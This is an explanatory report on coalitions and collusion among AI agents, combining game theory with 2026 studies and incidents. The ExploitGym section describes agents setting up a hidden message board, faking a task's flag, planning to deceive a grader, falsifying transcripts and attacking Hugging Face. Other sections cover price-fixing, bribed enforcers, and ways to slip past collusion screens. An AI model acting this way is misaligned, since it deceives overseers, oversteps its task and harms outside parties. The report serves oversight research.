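For each test, some games have no equilibrium that passes it. *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2026) shows that a prisoner's dilemma played once has no strong Nash equilibrium. Two defectors would gain by switching to cooperation together, and in every other outcome at least one player would gain by defecting alone. Mutual defection is coalition-proof, because each player would gain by breaking an agreement to cooperate. But some three-player games have no coalition-proof equilibrium.

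Liu and colleagues therefore look for the outcome that minimises the largest average gain available to any group. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, that outcome is a coin toss to decide which player cooperates and which defects. A player who decides before the toss to defect whatever the result gains 0.5 on average. If both players switch to mutual cooperation, each also gains 0.5 on average. If the starting outcome were mutual cooperation or mutual defection, the largest gain would be 2.

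### k-resilience and t-immunity

In a computer network, one party may control several machines and sacrifice some for its own benefit. *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory* (Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, 2006) therefore uses a stricter test. A joint strategy is k-resilient if no group of up to k players can deviate and benefit even one of its members. The test also covers cases where members take a loss because another player has hijacked them, threatened them or promised them a side payment (a transfer outside the rules of the main interaction).

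The test can be stricter than necessary. In the bribery example, compliance fails the test at k = 2 because the culprit could commit a breach and lose 2 so that a witness can collect the reward of 1. But together they would lose 1, so no side payment could make both better off.

A second condition protects the players outside the group. A strategy is t-immune if no group of up to t players can make the others worse off. These players may be faulty or malicious, or may want something unexpected. Abraham and colleagues give the example of people who shared files on the Gnutella network, although sharing seemed to have only drawbacks for them. Almost 70 per cent of users shared nothing, but the top 1 per cent of sharing computers supplied nearly half of all responses. Anchor, the agent that ignored penalties in the simulated town, is another such player.

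A (k, t)-robust strategy is t-immune, and no k players can gain by deviating from it, even if t unpredictable players help them.

These definitions help determine whether agents can do without a trusted mediator, such as an enforcer that collects reports and tells everyone what to do. *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (Abraham, Dolev and Halpern, 2007) determines when n players can get the same result by exchanging messages with each other, which depends on what else they have. The last column of the table gives the smallest group that can tolerate a coalition of 10 and another 5 players who behave unpredictably.

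| What the players have | Condition | Smallest n for k = 10, t = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Private messages | n > 3k + 3t | 46 |
| Known payoffs and a punishment that makes everyone worse off | n > 2k + 3t | 36 |
| Broadcast messages* | n > 2k + 2t | 31 |
| Cryptography* | n > k + 3t | 26 |
| Cryptography and a trusted directory of public keys* | n > k + t | 16 |

*A coalition may still make a small gain, which the players can reduce as far as they like.

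When k = 0, the first condition is the same as the bound for Byzantine agreement. In groups that are too small, messages cannot replace the mediator in some games, though they may in others.

A shared record could provide the broadcast messages, and a directory of the agents' keys would meet the condition in the last row. The group could then, in principle, tolerate a coalition of nearly all its members. But Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the agents would have to trust the directory instead of the mediator. The theorems also assume that the scheme with the mediator is already robust, so replacing the mediator does not help if a culprit can bribe the witnesses who report to it.

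Whether a coalition can gain by breaking the rules also depends on what its members can tell one another. In an example from the 2007 paper, one player can pass and earn 1, or guess a number, 0 or 1, that only a second player knows. A correct guess earns 5 and a wrong one loses 5, so guessing earns nothing on average and the player passes. But if the second player privately reveals the number, the first can earn 5 by guessing. Anyone who ignored private channels would wrongly conclude that passing is safe from coalitions.

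### False identities and copies of one model

Four witnesses protect against bribery only if they have separate interests. If one operator runs all four, it can collect the reward only once, so it gives up 1 by keeping them silent. Any payment between 1 and 4 then buys its silence, as with a single witness. If the operator also runs the culprit, it needs no bribe to stay silent.

An operator can create such witnesses by registering many accounts. Suppose it runs 10 of 100 agents, one of its agents breaks a rule, and the group picks witnesses at random from the other 99. Ninety of those are outsiders, run by other operators, so the group needs five witnesses to get at least four outsiders on average. If the operator registers another 900 accounts, only 90 of the other 999 agents are outsiders, and the group needs 45 witnesses to get the same number.

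False identities also push a group outside the bounds for replacing a mediator. With t = 0, the first condition is n > 3k, which the original group meets because 100 is more than 30. After the new registrations, k is 910 and n is 1,000, but the condition requires n to be at least 2,731. A group therefore needs to know who owns each account, or at least make new accounts expensive.

When copies of one model work for different owners, each owner still wants the reward for itself, so silence still costs at least 4. But the copies may all overlook the same breach or believe the same false excuse. If each witness misses a breach 20 per cent of the time, four independent witnesses all miss it only 0.16 per cent of the time, while four that always behave identically all miss it 20 per cent of the time.

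*Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) measured how alike copies of a model behave. In matching pennies, one player wins if the two players' choices match and the other wins if they differ, so both should be unpredictable. The study compared a model's replies to the same prompt sent in separate requests. In one of the two roles, independent copies playing the equilibrium would make the same choice half the time. When the models reasoned before answering and had no randomizer, two copies in that role made the same choice at least 83 per cent of the time in every game, with one exception.

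Agreement in this role was 99 per cent for Qwen3.8 27B, and a randomizer reduced it to between 50 and 61 per cent. For Gemma 4 31B, agreement remained at 93 and 98 per cent in two of the three games even with a randomizer. Real witnesses might agree less often, since they may have different instructions or see different parts of the record.

Similarity may also help agents to collude without communicating. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) found that, when models could not talk, those from the same family were better at coordinating their choices. If such agents settled on the same way of breaking a rule, the record would contain no message agreeing to it.

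### Splitting a coalition with targeted punishments

When agents meet repeatedly, the group can also punish a coalition after it acts. Ali and Liu (2026), in *Coalitions in Repeated Games*, study when this works. In their model, a plan specifies what the players do after every possible history. A plan is a perfect coalitional equilibrium if, after every history, no coalition can deviate in the current period and make all its members better off, given how the plan has players respond. Coalition members can agree on what to do now, but they cannot commit to what they will do later.

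Their opening example has three people, Ann, Bella and Carol, and a room for two. Each month they decide who shares it, with these payoffs:

| | With Ann | With Bella | With Carol | Alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann** | – | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| **Bella** | 2 | – | 3 | 1 |
| **Carol** | 3 | 2 | – | 1 |

If they chose only once, no pair would be stable. When Ann and Bella share, Bella would rather live with Carol, who would rather live with Bella than alone. The other two pairs are unstable for the same reason.

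Repetition allows Ann and Bella to stay together. The plan is that if Bella leaves for Carol, then from the next month Ann and Carol share the room and Bella lives alone. Bella would get 3 for one month and 1 in every later month, instead of 2 throughout. With payoffs expressed as a discounted average per month, she stays if

(1 − δ) × 3 + δ × 1 ≤ 2, or δ ≥ 1/2.

The threat is credible because the plan protects the new pair in the same way. If Ann leaves Carol for Bella, Bella and Carol share from the next month and Ann lives alone.

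Carol escapes punishment for luring Bella away and ends up with her favourite roommate. This does not weaken the deterrent, because a coalition needs the consent of all its members. The group only has to make one member unwilling to take part. Ali and Liu call that member the scapegoat.

They prove that such punishments work very generally. If players are patient enough and no two of them have fully aligned interests, deterring coalitions is no harder than deterring individuals. Two players' interests are fully aligned if their payoffs satisfy

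vⱼ(a) = k × vᵢ(a) + c

for every outcome a, where k is a positive constant and c is any constant. Whatever hurts one then also hurts the other, so the group cannot single out a scapegoat, and the two behave like one player. Any conflict of interest between them, however slight, makes targeted punishment possible. But the theorem doesn't say how patient the players must be, and it assumes that everyone sees which coalition deviated.

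When one operator runs several agents for its own profit, their interests are fully aligned, so punishing one agent more than another cannot turn them against each other. The group instead has to impose a penalty that outweighs the operator's total gain.

Ali and Liu's test also shows that the threat to defect forever, which sustained cooperation in the two-player prisoner's dilemma, is not credible if the players can deviate together. Once the punishment begins, both players would gain by agreeing to cooperate for a period, which would earn them 3 each instead of 1.

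An unequal punishment avoids this problem. After a breach, the culprit cooperates for one period while the victim defects, and then both cooperate again. If the culprit refuses, it faces the same punishment in the next period. The victim earns 5 during the punishment, so it has no reason to cancel the punishment. The culprit gains 2 from the breach and loses 3 one period later, so it has no incentive to breach if δ ≥ 2/3.

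### Secret payments

Ali and Liu show that side payments from the other members to the scapegoat protect a coalition only if the payments are secret. When everyone can see who paid whom, the plan can make the choice of scapegoat depend on the payments.

In their example, a firm can buy up to 10 units per period from either of two suppliers. Each unit is worth $1 to the firm and costs nothing to produce. Suppose the three agree that the firm keeps $4 of the surplus and each supplier gets $3. The firm and one supplier could exclude the other supplier and split the whole $10.

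If payments are public and δ = 2/3, the group can prevent this with a simple rule. If the firm excludes a supplier and keeps at least $4, the suppliers get nothing in later periods and the firm gets everything. The supplier that helped the firm gets at most $6 once, a discounted average of $2 per period, so it prefers its usual $3 and refuses to take part. If the firm keeps less than $4, the group ignores the deviation and the firm loses money, so the firm refuses.

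If payments are secret, the other supplier sees that the two have made a deal but not how they divided the money. Suppose it responds by switching permanently to the outcome in which the firm gets everything. The firm can then pay its partner the full $10 in the first period. The partner's discounted average is $3.33, more than $3, and the firm's is $6.67, more than $4. Ali and Liu prove that no other plan would work either. A coalition that can pay secretly can guarantee itself as much in total as a single player with the same powers could.

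The only outcomes left in this example are those in the core, the set of outcomes that no group could improve on for all its members by dealing only with one another. The core here contains one outcome, in which the firm keeps the entire $10. If the firm and either supplier together received less than $10, they could exclude the other supplier and share the difference.

Ali and Liu apply this reasoning to a labour market in which firms and workers meet repeatedly. If past wages are public and the players are patient, they can sustain any feasible division of the gains that leaves everyone better off than being unmatched. If only the employer and the worker know the wage, the players can sustain only outcomes in the core, however patient they are. This is because a firm that poaches a worker can hide how much it paid, so the others cannot tailor their punishment to the deal.

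Public wages can help either workers or firms, depending on how many workers are available. When workers are plentiful and wages are secret, workers compete for jobs and earn little. Making wages public lets them hold out together for more. When workers are scarce, public wages let firms agree not to outbid one another.

These results suggest that an audit trail should record payments between agents as carefully as their actions. A record that shows only who took part in a breach does not show which member would be easiest to turn against the others. Recording every payment is hard, since agents can compensate one another with computing time, data, a favourable review or a favour on another platform.

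Even partial coverage may help if it makes payments expensive to hide. In the supplier example, the partner must receive more than $9 to join the firm. If the firm can pay at most the $10 it earns in that period, the deal fails once hiding the payment costs more than a tenth of its value.

### Loyalty, renegotiation and habit

Targeted punishment relies on each member caring only about its own payoff. Suppose Bella and Carol care about their combined payoff. While Bella lives with Ann, Bella and Carol together get 2 + 1 = 3 a month. If Bella moves in with Carol, they get 5 in the first month and, once the punishment begins, 4 in every later month (1 for Bella and 3 for Carol). The threat fails at every value of δ because the pair is better off even while Bella is being punished.

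If every pair behaved like this, no plan would work. Each pair can get 5 by sharing the room, so the three pairs' totals would have to add up to at least 15. But the three people's payoffs never add up to more than 6, and each person belongs to two pairs, so the pairs' totals add up to at most 12. Secret payments have the same effect even without loyalty, because Carol can compensate Bella for her loss.

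Ali and Liu also assume that a coalition cannot change what everyone expects to happen later. Miller and Watson (2025), in *Coalitions and Recurrent Negotiation in Multilateral Relational Contracts*, consider a group of insiders who frequently renegotiate their agreement. Because outsiders take no part in these talks, the insiders' promises to them cannot extend beyond the next renegotiation. If the insiders renegotiate every period, they can reward outsiders only with direct payments. Such insiders could not keep an outside witness silent by promising future favours. They could still pay the witness, but a record of payments might expose the bribe.

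All these models assume that agents collude only while they gain from it. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, tested this with pairs of language-model agents that had learned, for a reward, to approve each other's work without the evidence the rules required. After learning that the reward had ended, the pairs still did this in 56, 97 and 100 per cent of episodes for the three language models tested. An unexplained penalty of 10 points for each such approval had no significant effect, but erasing both agents' memories ended the practice in every case. A penalty that outweighs the gains from collusion may therefore fail to stop agents that are already colluding.

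## Collusion observed among AI agents, and how well it is detected

Cahyono's pairs of agents learned to collude from a reward, and then did so out of habit. In several cases from 2026, agents broke rules together or kept prices high without being told to.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, on tens of thousands of agents at once. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called the flag, as proof. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another. By one estimate, 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs cannot be broken into through the specified weakness, which left many agents with an impossible task.

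*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what the agents did. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They found that some agents noticed traces of others in a shared store of software packages and began leaving messages there. About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board, and by 13 July they had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

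Within hours the agents worked out how to produce the flag for any task without breaking into anything. They held back from submitting it because they believed a grader would read their transcripts, the logs of their actions, and disqualify any agent that had taken a shortcut. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI used no such grader. Expecting an audit led the agents to look for ways to deceive the grader rather than return to the rules. They attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how the grading worked.

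About 700 agents took part in the attack. While it was growing on 11 July, 533 agents were active on the board, and more than 90 per cent of them soon joined. Their reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they expected it to help the group's research on cheating and were generally inclined to help their peers.

The group was somewhat organised. One agent sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that originated with it. Agents could also ask one another to pause an action, or veto it. After a case of accidental impersonation, at least 19 agents published keys and the group sent 429 signed messages, which suggests that signatures can also help rule-breakers trust one another.

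Some agents risked failing their own task to obtain information for the rest. Recruiters looked for agents that had almost used up their computing budget or expected the grader to disqualify them anyway, so many of those who agreed had little to lose. One of these agents hesitated until another argued that the result would "save hundreds". However, one agent agreed to end its run with a very large budget left. Agents willing to make such sacrifices are hard to deter by punishing them individually.

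According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, there is currently no evidence that any of the 1,200 agents tried to report or stop the group.

### Who noticed, and from which records

The table combines the accounts of OpenAI and of Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date | Who noticed | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
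| 27 June | OpenAI's on-call staff | Alert about network scanning, which they traced to agents using an earlier message board | Let the test continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI's incident responders | Alert after heavy use by agents crashed the package store | Took the store offline; tests resumed on 7 July |
| By 13 July | Hugging Face | Related warning signs in its security data | Locked the agents out and disclosed the attack on 16 July |
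| 19 July | OpenAI | Alert about unusual requests during a later break-in at its own systems | Stopped ExploitGym |
| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face | The same stolen credentials in both investigations | Connected the attack to OpenAI's agents |

OpenAI had extensive evidence on its own servers. The main board eventually held about 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files. Staff had found an earlier board in June, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise how significant it was. It acknowledges that some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

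Hugging Face's AI agents reconstructed the attack's timeline in hours from more than 17,000 logged events, but on 16 July the company still didn't know which model had driven the attack. It found out four days later, when the two companies compared credentials. Neither company's records were enough alone, just as one reader's copy of a log can't reveal that the operator is showing other readers a different version.

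In the investigators' dataset, at least 20 per cent of agents expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained falsified entries. Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious tests, but they cannot rule out subtler falsifications. Agents that explained their motive said they wanted to deceive the automated grader, not people.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts, which they estimate cover a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board between 7 and 13 July. The agents also sent some messages by other routes, and the investigation covered only events from 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators say that nothing important to their conclusions is missing except where they note it. They took no payment but used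 about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues add that they made some editing decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in.

The investigators' greatest difficulty was the amount of material, so they delegated most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These copies made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. The investigators could not rule out that some of the copies lied.

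### Fixing prices and dividing markets

Agents have also colluded in simulated markets. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game in which three to eight agents with equal costs sold goods, each aiming to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. They also matched one another's prices to the penny without any direct channel, by reading a public list.

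Matching prices alone are weak evidence of collusion, because sellers with identical costs would also charge the same price if they competed fiercely. That price would be close to cost, so an overseer needs to check how high prices are as well as whether they match. Neves and Bussmann (2026) found prices above the competitive level in a two-firm game between language-model agents that had not been instructed to collude. Whether the simulation ran in English or Portuguese also affected the results.

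*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested whether sanctions can stop such behaviour. It used a Cournot market, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Two agents each ran a firm that could make two goods. They saw the history of the market but could not talk to each other. The design follows a 2024 experiment by Lin and colleagues, in which each firm could make one good more cheaply than its rival and the firms often divided the market between them.

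In Lin and colleagues' set-up, the price of each good is 100 minus half the total output. One firm makes the first good for 40 per unit and the other for 50, and the costs are reversed for the second good. In the competitive equilibrium, the cheaper producer of a good makes about 47 units and the other about 27, and the price is 63. If each firm makes only the good it can produce more cheaply, it does best by making 60 units at a price of 70. Each firm's profit then rises from about 1,444 to 1,800 per round. Deterring firms from dividing the market this way requires an expected penalty of at least 356 per round.

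Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three conditions: no rules, a written ban on collusion in each agent's prompt, and a public "governance graph". The graph listed each status a firm could have (active, warned, fined or suspended) and what moved it from one to another. A program without a language model monitored the firms' output and market shares, applied the sanctions and logged each one. Fines started at 35 per cent of a round's profit and rose to 100 per cent. Each condition had 90 runs, 15 for each of the six pairings of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

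The researchers rated each run from 0 (no sign of collusion) to 4 (severe collusion), based on how much each firm specialised and how much a single firm dominated each good, compared with the competitive equilibrium.

| | No rules | Ban in the prompt | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs rated 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs rated 4 | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

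The ban alone made little difference, while the graph lowered the average for all six pairings. But the program based its sanctions largely on the same two measures that determined the ratings, so the agents may have learned to keep those measures low without competing harder. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms could game fixed thresholds. Total profit fell by 16 per cent compared with the condition without rules, but fines also reduce profit, so the fall doesn't establish whether the agents competed harder.

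The threat of sanctions also did not keep most agents compliant from the start. The program took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings and 427 fines. Every round, the agents also read a notice with their status and advice on how to recover it, so some of the improvement may come from the advice. The experiment had only two firms, so it can't show whether the graph would work in a market with many firms.

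### Agreement, training or incentives

Agents can behave similarly for at least three reasons: they agreed to, they learned the same habits in training, or they are responding separately to the same incentives.

Copies of one model often act alike without agreeing to. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 30 agents started work on a computer game at the same time, and 18 of them gave their copy of the code the same name. A screen for identical names would have flagged at least 153 of the 435 pairs of agents as suspicious. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that could communicate settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same moment, which reduced their payoffs. Anthropic expects agents in the real world to vary more, because they will have different histories and run on different models.

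Agents that run on different models can still collude. In the Cournot market without rules, pairs running on two different models averaged a collusion rating of 3.22, compared with 2.98 for pairs running on the same model. This suggests that incentives mattered more than identical training, although models from different companies may have learned similar ideas about business.

Learning can also produce a collusive pattern by accident. Fortune reported on a study that found this in trading bots and called it "artificial stupidity". The bots permanently gave up a risky strategy after a bad result. All of them ended up trading cautiously, even when bolder trades would have earned more, and in the long run this caution benefited them as a group.

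The July incident probably involved all three causes. The agents made explicit plans on the board, and many of them had the same kind of impossible task. About 95 per cent of those involved ran on a single research model, which OpenAI says it trained for persistence and for collaboration between agents.

The right remedy depends on the cause. A penalty can break up an agreement, but it may do little about a habit that every copy of a model shares. Retraining or using a wider mix of models is more promising for that. In an experiment, researchers can separate the causes by closing the private channel, changing the payoffs or checking how often isolated copies make the same choice. Someone overseeing a real market usually can't make these comparisons, because they see only how events actually unfolded.

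### A screen for voting blocs

Statistical screens look for patterns that would be unlikely if agents acted independently. Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *AgentCity*, propose one for an economy in which agents with different owners vote on how to divide work. Each agent ranks all the proposals, and the screen compares every pair of rankings.

The first measure is Kendall's rank correlation,

τ = (a − b)/(a + b),

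where a is the number of pairs of proposals that both agents put in the same order and b the number that they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 1, exactly reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated ones give about 0. The second measure is the overlap between the two agents' favourites: the number of proposals on both lists divided by the number on either list. With five proposals, A to E, and lists of three favourites, the results might be:

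| Agent | Ranking | τ with agent 1 | Overlap with agent 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D, E | – | – |
| 2 | A, C, B, D, E | 0.8 | 1 |
| 3 | D, B, E, A, C | −0.2 | 0.2 |

Five proposals make ten pairs. Agents 1 and 2 disagree only about the order of B and C, so τ = (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. Agents 1 and 3 agree on four pairs and disagree on six. Their lists of favourites contain five different proposals in total, and only B is on both.

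The screen flags pairs of agents whose scores exceed set thresholds. If a suspected bloc has enough votes to decide the outcome, the system delays the proposal, and a human panel can examine the evidence and impose sanctions.

False alarms become much rarer when agents rank more proposals. Ruan and Zhang's main experiment has 200 agents, which form 19,900 pairs. If the agents ranked five proposals at random and the group flagged every pair with τ of at least 0.8, it would flag about 830 pairs. With ten proposals, it would flag only about four. A bloc of five colluders forms just ten pairs, which would be hard to find among 830 false alarms.

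Honest agents do not rank proposals at random, though. Copies of one model may favour the same proposals, as may agents whose owners have similar interests. AgentCity also shows all voters the same performance data before they debate, which could make honest rankings more alike. As a baseline, AgentCity takes a straw poll before the debate. If two agents already agreed in the poll, their later agreement is less suspicious, but colluders could also coordinate before the poll.

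Ruan and Zhang planned to test the screen by adding a bloc of five agents instructed to submit identical rankings. They predicted that it would catch at least 80 per cent of blocs of this size or larger within two rounds of voting. They acknowledge that identical rankings are the "maximally detectable case", and leave partial or occasional coordination to later work. They add that a bloc that coordinates only on important votes may escape detection indefinitely.

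A slightly subtler bloc could evade the screen while giving up little. Suppose its members all rank the same proposal first and the other nine at random. Any two members would agree on the nine pairs that include their favourite and, on average, on half of the remaining 36, so their average τ would be 9/45 = 0.2. Under AgentCity's voting rule, which compares proposals two at a time, they would all still support their favourite against every other proposal.

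### Methods from antitrust

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) surveys the methods competition authorities have long used against firms that collude in secret, and considers how to apply them to AI agents.

Authorities already screen electricity prices and bids for public contracts to decide where to investigate, then look for proof in a deeper audit. This two-step approach suits AI agents, since their logs can offer far more data than a cartel's bids, but it will produce many false alarms because collusion is rare and similar models can behave alike without colluding. AI overseers have also missed collusion in tests. Mohsin and Rahman (2026) report in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* that in 57 per cent of attempts no colluder argued for the group's secret goal in public.

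Leniency programmes give immunity to the first cartel member to confess. In 2016 the European Commission fined truck manufacturers €2.93 billion for fixing prices. MAN, which had revealed the cartel, avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion, and others received smaller reductions for cooperating later. Idowu and colleagues propose the same approach for agents. The first to report a scheme and hand over its logs would escape punishment, and those that reported later would receive less leniency.

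They argue that each agent would then have an incentive to confess first. That incentive depends on the risk of discovery. Suppose two agents each expect to gain another 10 from continuing to collude, and each must pay a fine of 30 if someone exposes them. An agent that confesses first pays nothing, but the collusion ends. If the overseer has a 10 per cent chance of discovering the scheme unaided, an agent that trusts its partner expects 10 − 3 = 7 from silence and 0 from confessing, so it stays silent. The chance of discovery must exceed 10/30, or one third, for confession to be better whatever the partner does. Below that level, leniency works only on agents that suspect their partners might confess, so it can only supplement other methods of detection.

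Copies of one model may have little reason for such suspicion if they expect one another to make the same choice. Leniency also has no effect on agents that ignore fines or that all belong to one owner. It might have more effect on agents like those in July that believed they had already failed, because a promise to restore their chance of passing would have given them a reason to report the others.

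Leniency depends on sanctions, and sanctions also require an offender that stays identifiable. Idowu and colleagues point out that a developer can copy or slightly change an agent and present it as new. It is also hard to establish which part of an agent's training led it to collude. AgentCity avoids some of this difficulty by registering a human owner for every agent and making the owner pay.

Structural measures make collusion harder in the first place. In a sealed-bid auction, a cartel member can undercut the others without their noticing in time to respond. New competitors can also break up an arrangement. France's three mobile operators avoided offering cheap plans until a fourth company entered the market in 2012, and then launched low-cost brands of their own. A new agent might have less effect if it runs on the same model as the others and adopts the same prices.

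For AI agents, the most direct structural measure is to deny them a shared communication channel. Developers can do this far more easily than an authority can stop executives from meeting, but any service the agents share could give them a way around it, as OpenAI's package store did in July. Denying them a channel also would not have stopped the agents in Anthropic's pricing game from matching prices, because a public price list was enough for them to do so.

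## When disclosure weakens cooperation

The public list in Anthropic's pricing game helped the agents collude because each could immediately see what the others charged. A public record can also weaken cooperation if agents see that violations go unpunished, or if they treat others differently after seeing their group, history or payoffs.

### Learning that breaches go unpunished

An agent that weighs gains against losses responds to the sanction it expects, which may differ from the one it would face. Suppose an agent gains 2 from a breach and loses 10 if it is sanctioned. It complies if it thinks the chance of a sanction is at least 20 per cent. If it had guessed 50 per cent, and a public record shows that only 5 per cent of breaches lead to a sanction, it now has a reason to break the rule. A record of strict enforcement has the opposite effect on an agent that had underestimated the chance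 of a sanction.

Tax compliance may work this way. Muthukrishna (2018) points out in *Corruption, Cooperation, and the Evolution of Prosocial Institutions* that most people in the United States and Britain pay their taxes, although the authorities could not prosecute widespread evasion. People may keep paying as long as the system seems fair and everyone else seems to comply.

Muthukrishna and three colleagues tested disclosure in a 2017 experiment with 274 people in Canada, who played a public goods game in groups of four to seven. In each round, a randomly chosen leader could use tax money to punish the others. In the "bribery game", players could also offer the leader some of their 10 points, and the leader could respond to each player by taking the payment, punishing them or doing nothing. Leaders gained points in that round by taking a payment but not by punishing a free rider. Average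 contributions fell by 25 per cent when bribery was possible.

The researchers then tried two kinds of disclosure. Partial disclosure showed players what the leader had contributed. Full disclosure also showed every player's contribution and bribe, without names, and how the leader responded to each. The table shows, in standard deviations, how contributions differed from those under secret bribery. Each player got back 0.3 points for every point in the pool when the return was low, and 0.6 when it was high. A strong leader could take away three times as many points as a weak one for the same tax money.

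| Leader | Return on contributions | Partial disclosure | Full disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Low | −0.10 | −0.01 |
| Weak | High | +0.09 | +0.24 |
| Strong | Low | −0.01 | +0.47 |
| Strong | High | +0.13 | +0.32 |

Full disclosure helped in three of the four settings. With strong leaders and low returns, it raised contributions almost to their level without bribery. With weak leaders and low returns, full disclosure made no difference, and partial disclosure lowered contributions further. Muthukrishna explains that where bribery makes sense and nobody can stop it, players only learn from disclosure how much to pay.

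Other evidence favours disclosure more clearly. *Transparency reduces bribery by shaping beliefs in a public goods experiment*, by Corrado, Corrado and Marazzi, reports that people offered more bribes when information about corruption was not public. A computer played the official, so disclosure could not embarrass or expose a human enforcer.

### Bribed enforcers among AI agents

In *When Transparency Backfires*, Baltaji and Varshney (2026) adapted the bribery game for language models. Each of their 4,320 games had five players and lasted 15 rounds. Every player received 10 points per round, and each point in the pool returned 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 points to each player. One player led throughout and had one of two budgets for fining the others. Unlike the human leaders, this leader could take a payment and still punish the player who made it.

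In each game, all the language-model players ran on the same model, either GPT-5.6 Luna or Claude Haiku 5.5, with instructions to maximise their own earnings. Some leaders had no other goal. Others were also responsible for maximising the group's earnings, and a third set had to put the group's earnings first if the two goals conflicted.

The researchers compared games without payments, games with payments, and games with payments in which a script replaced one member. The script contributed nothing and offered the leader 1 point in every round. In half the games of each kind, all players saw everyone's past contributions, the offers to the leader, the leader's responses and the fines. Notes attached to the offers stayed private.

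Luna's leaders went easy on members who paid. These are the average fines on members who contributed nothing, in games with secret payments and no script:

| Leader's goal | Fine without an offer | Fine with an offer |
|---|---|---|
| Own earnings | 7.7 | 1.8 |
| Own and group earnings | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| Group first | 2.3 | 0.7 |

Members chose whether to pay, so other differences between them could explain part of the gap. Disclosure did not remove the gap, since free riders that paid still received fines 58 to 90 per cent lower. Luna members that paid, contributed nothing and escaped a fine usually paid and contributed nothing again in the next round.

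Members of the Haiku groups hardly ever offered payments. Baltaji and Varshney conclude that the problem in those groups was badly judged punishment, which used up much of what members gained by cooperating.

The next table shows how much more or less groups earned with disclosure than without it. The figures for games without payments come from comparing the groups' average earnings.

| Model | Leader's goal | No payments | Payments | Payments and scripted free rider |
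|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Own earnings | +6.4% | −7.3%* | −15.2%* |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Own and group earnings | +4.5% | −1.5% | −12.4%* |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Group first | +1.2% | −2.0% | −3.5% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Own earnings | −1.7% | +3.7% | −4.5%* |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Own and group earnings | −1.4% | +0.8% | −6.1%* |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Group first | +6.7% | +9.1%* | −8.6%* |

*Statistically significant (p < 0.05). The researchers did not report a test for the games without payments.

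In Luna's groups, disclosure seemed harmless or helpful when there were no bribes to reveal, and most harmful when a free rider was openly paying the leader. The percentages understate the damage because five players who contribute nothing and pay no fines still earn 50 points between them. With the script present, Luna groups under self-interested leaders earned an average of 72.2 points without disclosure and 61.2 with it, so disclosure cut their gain from cooperating from 22.2 points to 11.2. Members' contributions fell from 6.29 to 3.15 points per round. Across Luna's groups, members' own offers to the leader grew at least ninefold with disclosure, though from 0.05 points per round or less.

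Some loss of earnings was unavoidable because the script contributed nothing, so Baltaji and Varshney calculated how much further earnings fell. Without disclosure, this further loss was at most 9.0 per cent of earnings, and Haiku groups whose leader put the group first made up part of the missing contribution. With disclosure, the further loss was between 10.9 and 16.5 per cent for both models and all three leader goals.

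Haiku's members did not copy the script's bribes, so copying cannot explain their losses. Baltaji and Varshney suggest that just seeing a free rider, even one the leader fines, can lead others to contribute less.

Disclosure did help one kind of group. Without the script, Haiku groups whose leader put the group first earned 9.1 per cent more with disclosure, and their members contributed 44 per cent more. These groups earned the least of any without disclosure, so they had the most room to improve.

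The games disclosed everything at once, so their results don't separate the effect of seeing other members free-ride from the effect of seeing the leader allow it. The games also had only five players, a fixed leader whom members could not replace even if corrupt, and a script that never adjusted its offer after a fine. Baltaji and Varshney cite an experiment by Seyedin and colleagues in which full disclosure of the results made leaders who wanted to stay in office keep their promises. Exposing an enforcer may therefore do more good when someone can remove it.

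### How published prices help cartels

The economist George Stigler argued in 1964 that firms can collude only if they can detect one another's secret price cuts. Suppose a cartel member gains G per month from secret discounts until its rivals find out after m months. The price war that follows costs it L in every later month. Staying loyal to the cartel pays when

G(1 + δ + … + δᵐ⁻¹) ≤ L(δᵐ + δᵐ⁺¹ + …),

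which simplifies to

**δᵐ ≥ G/(G + L).**

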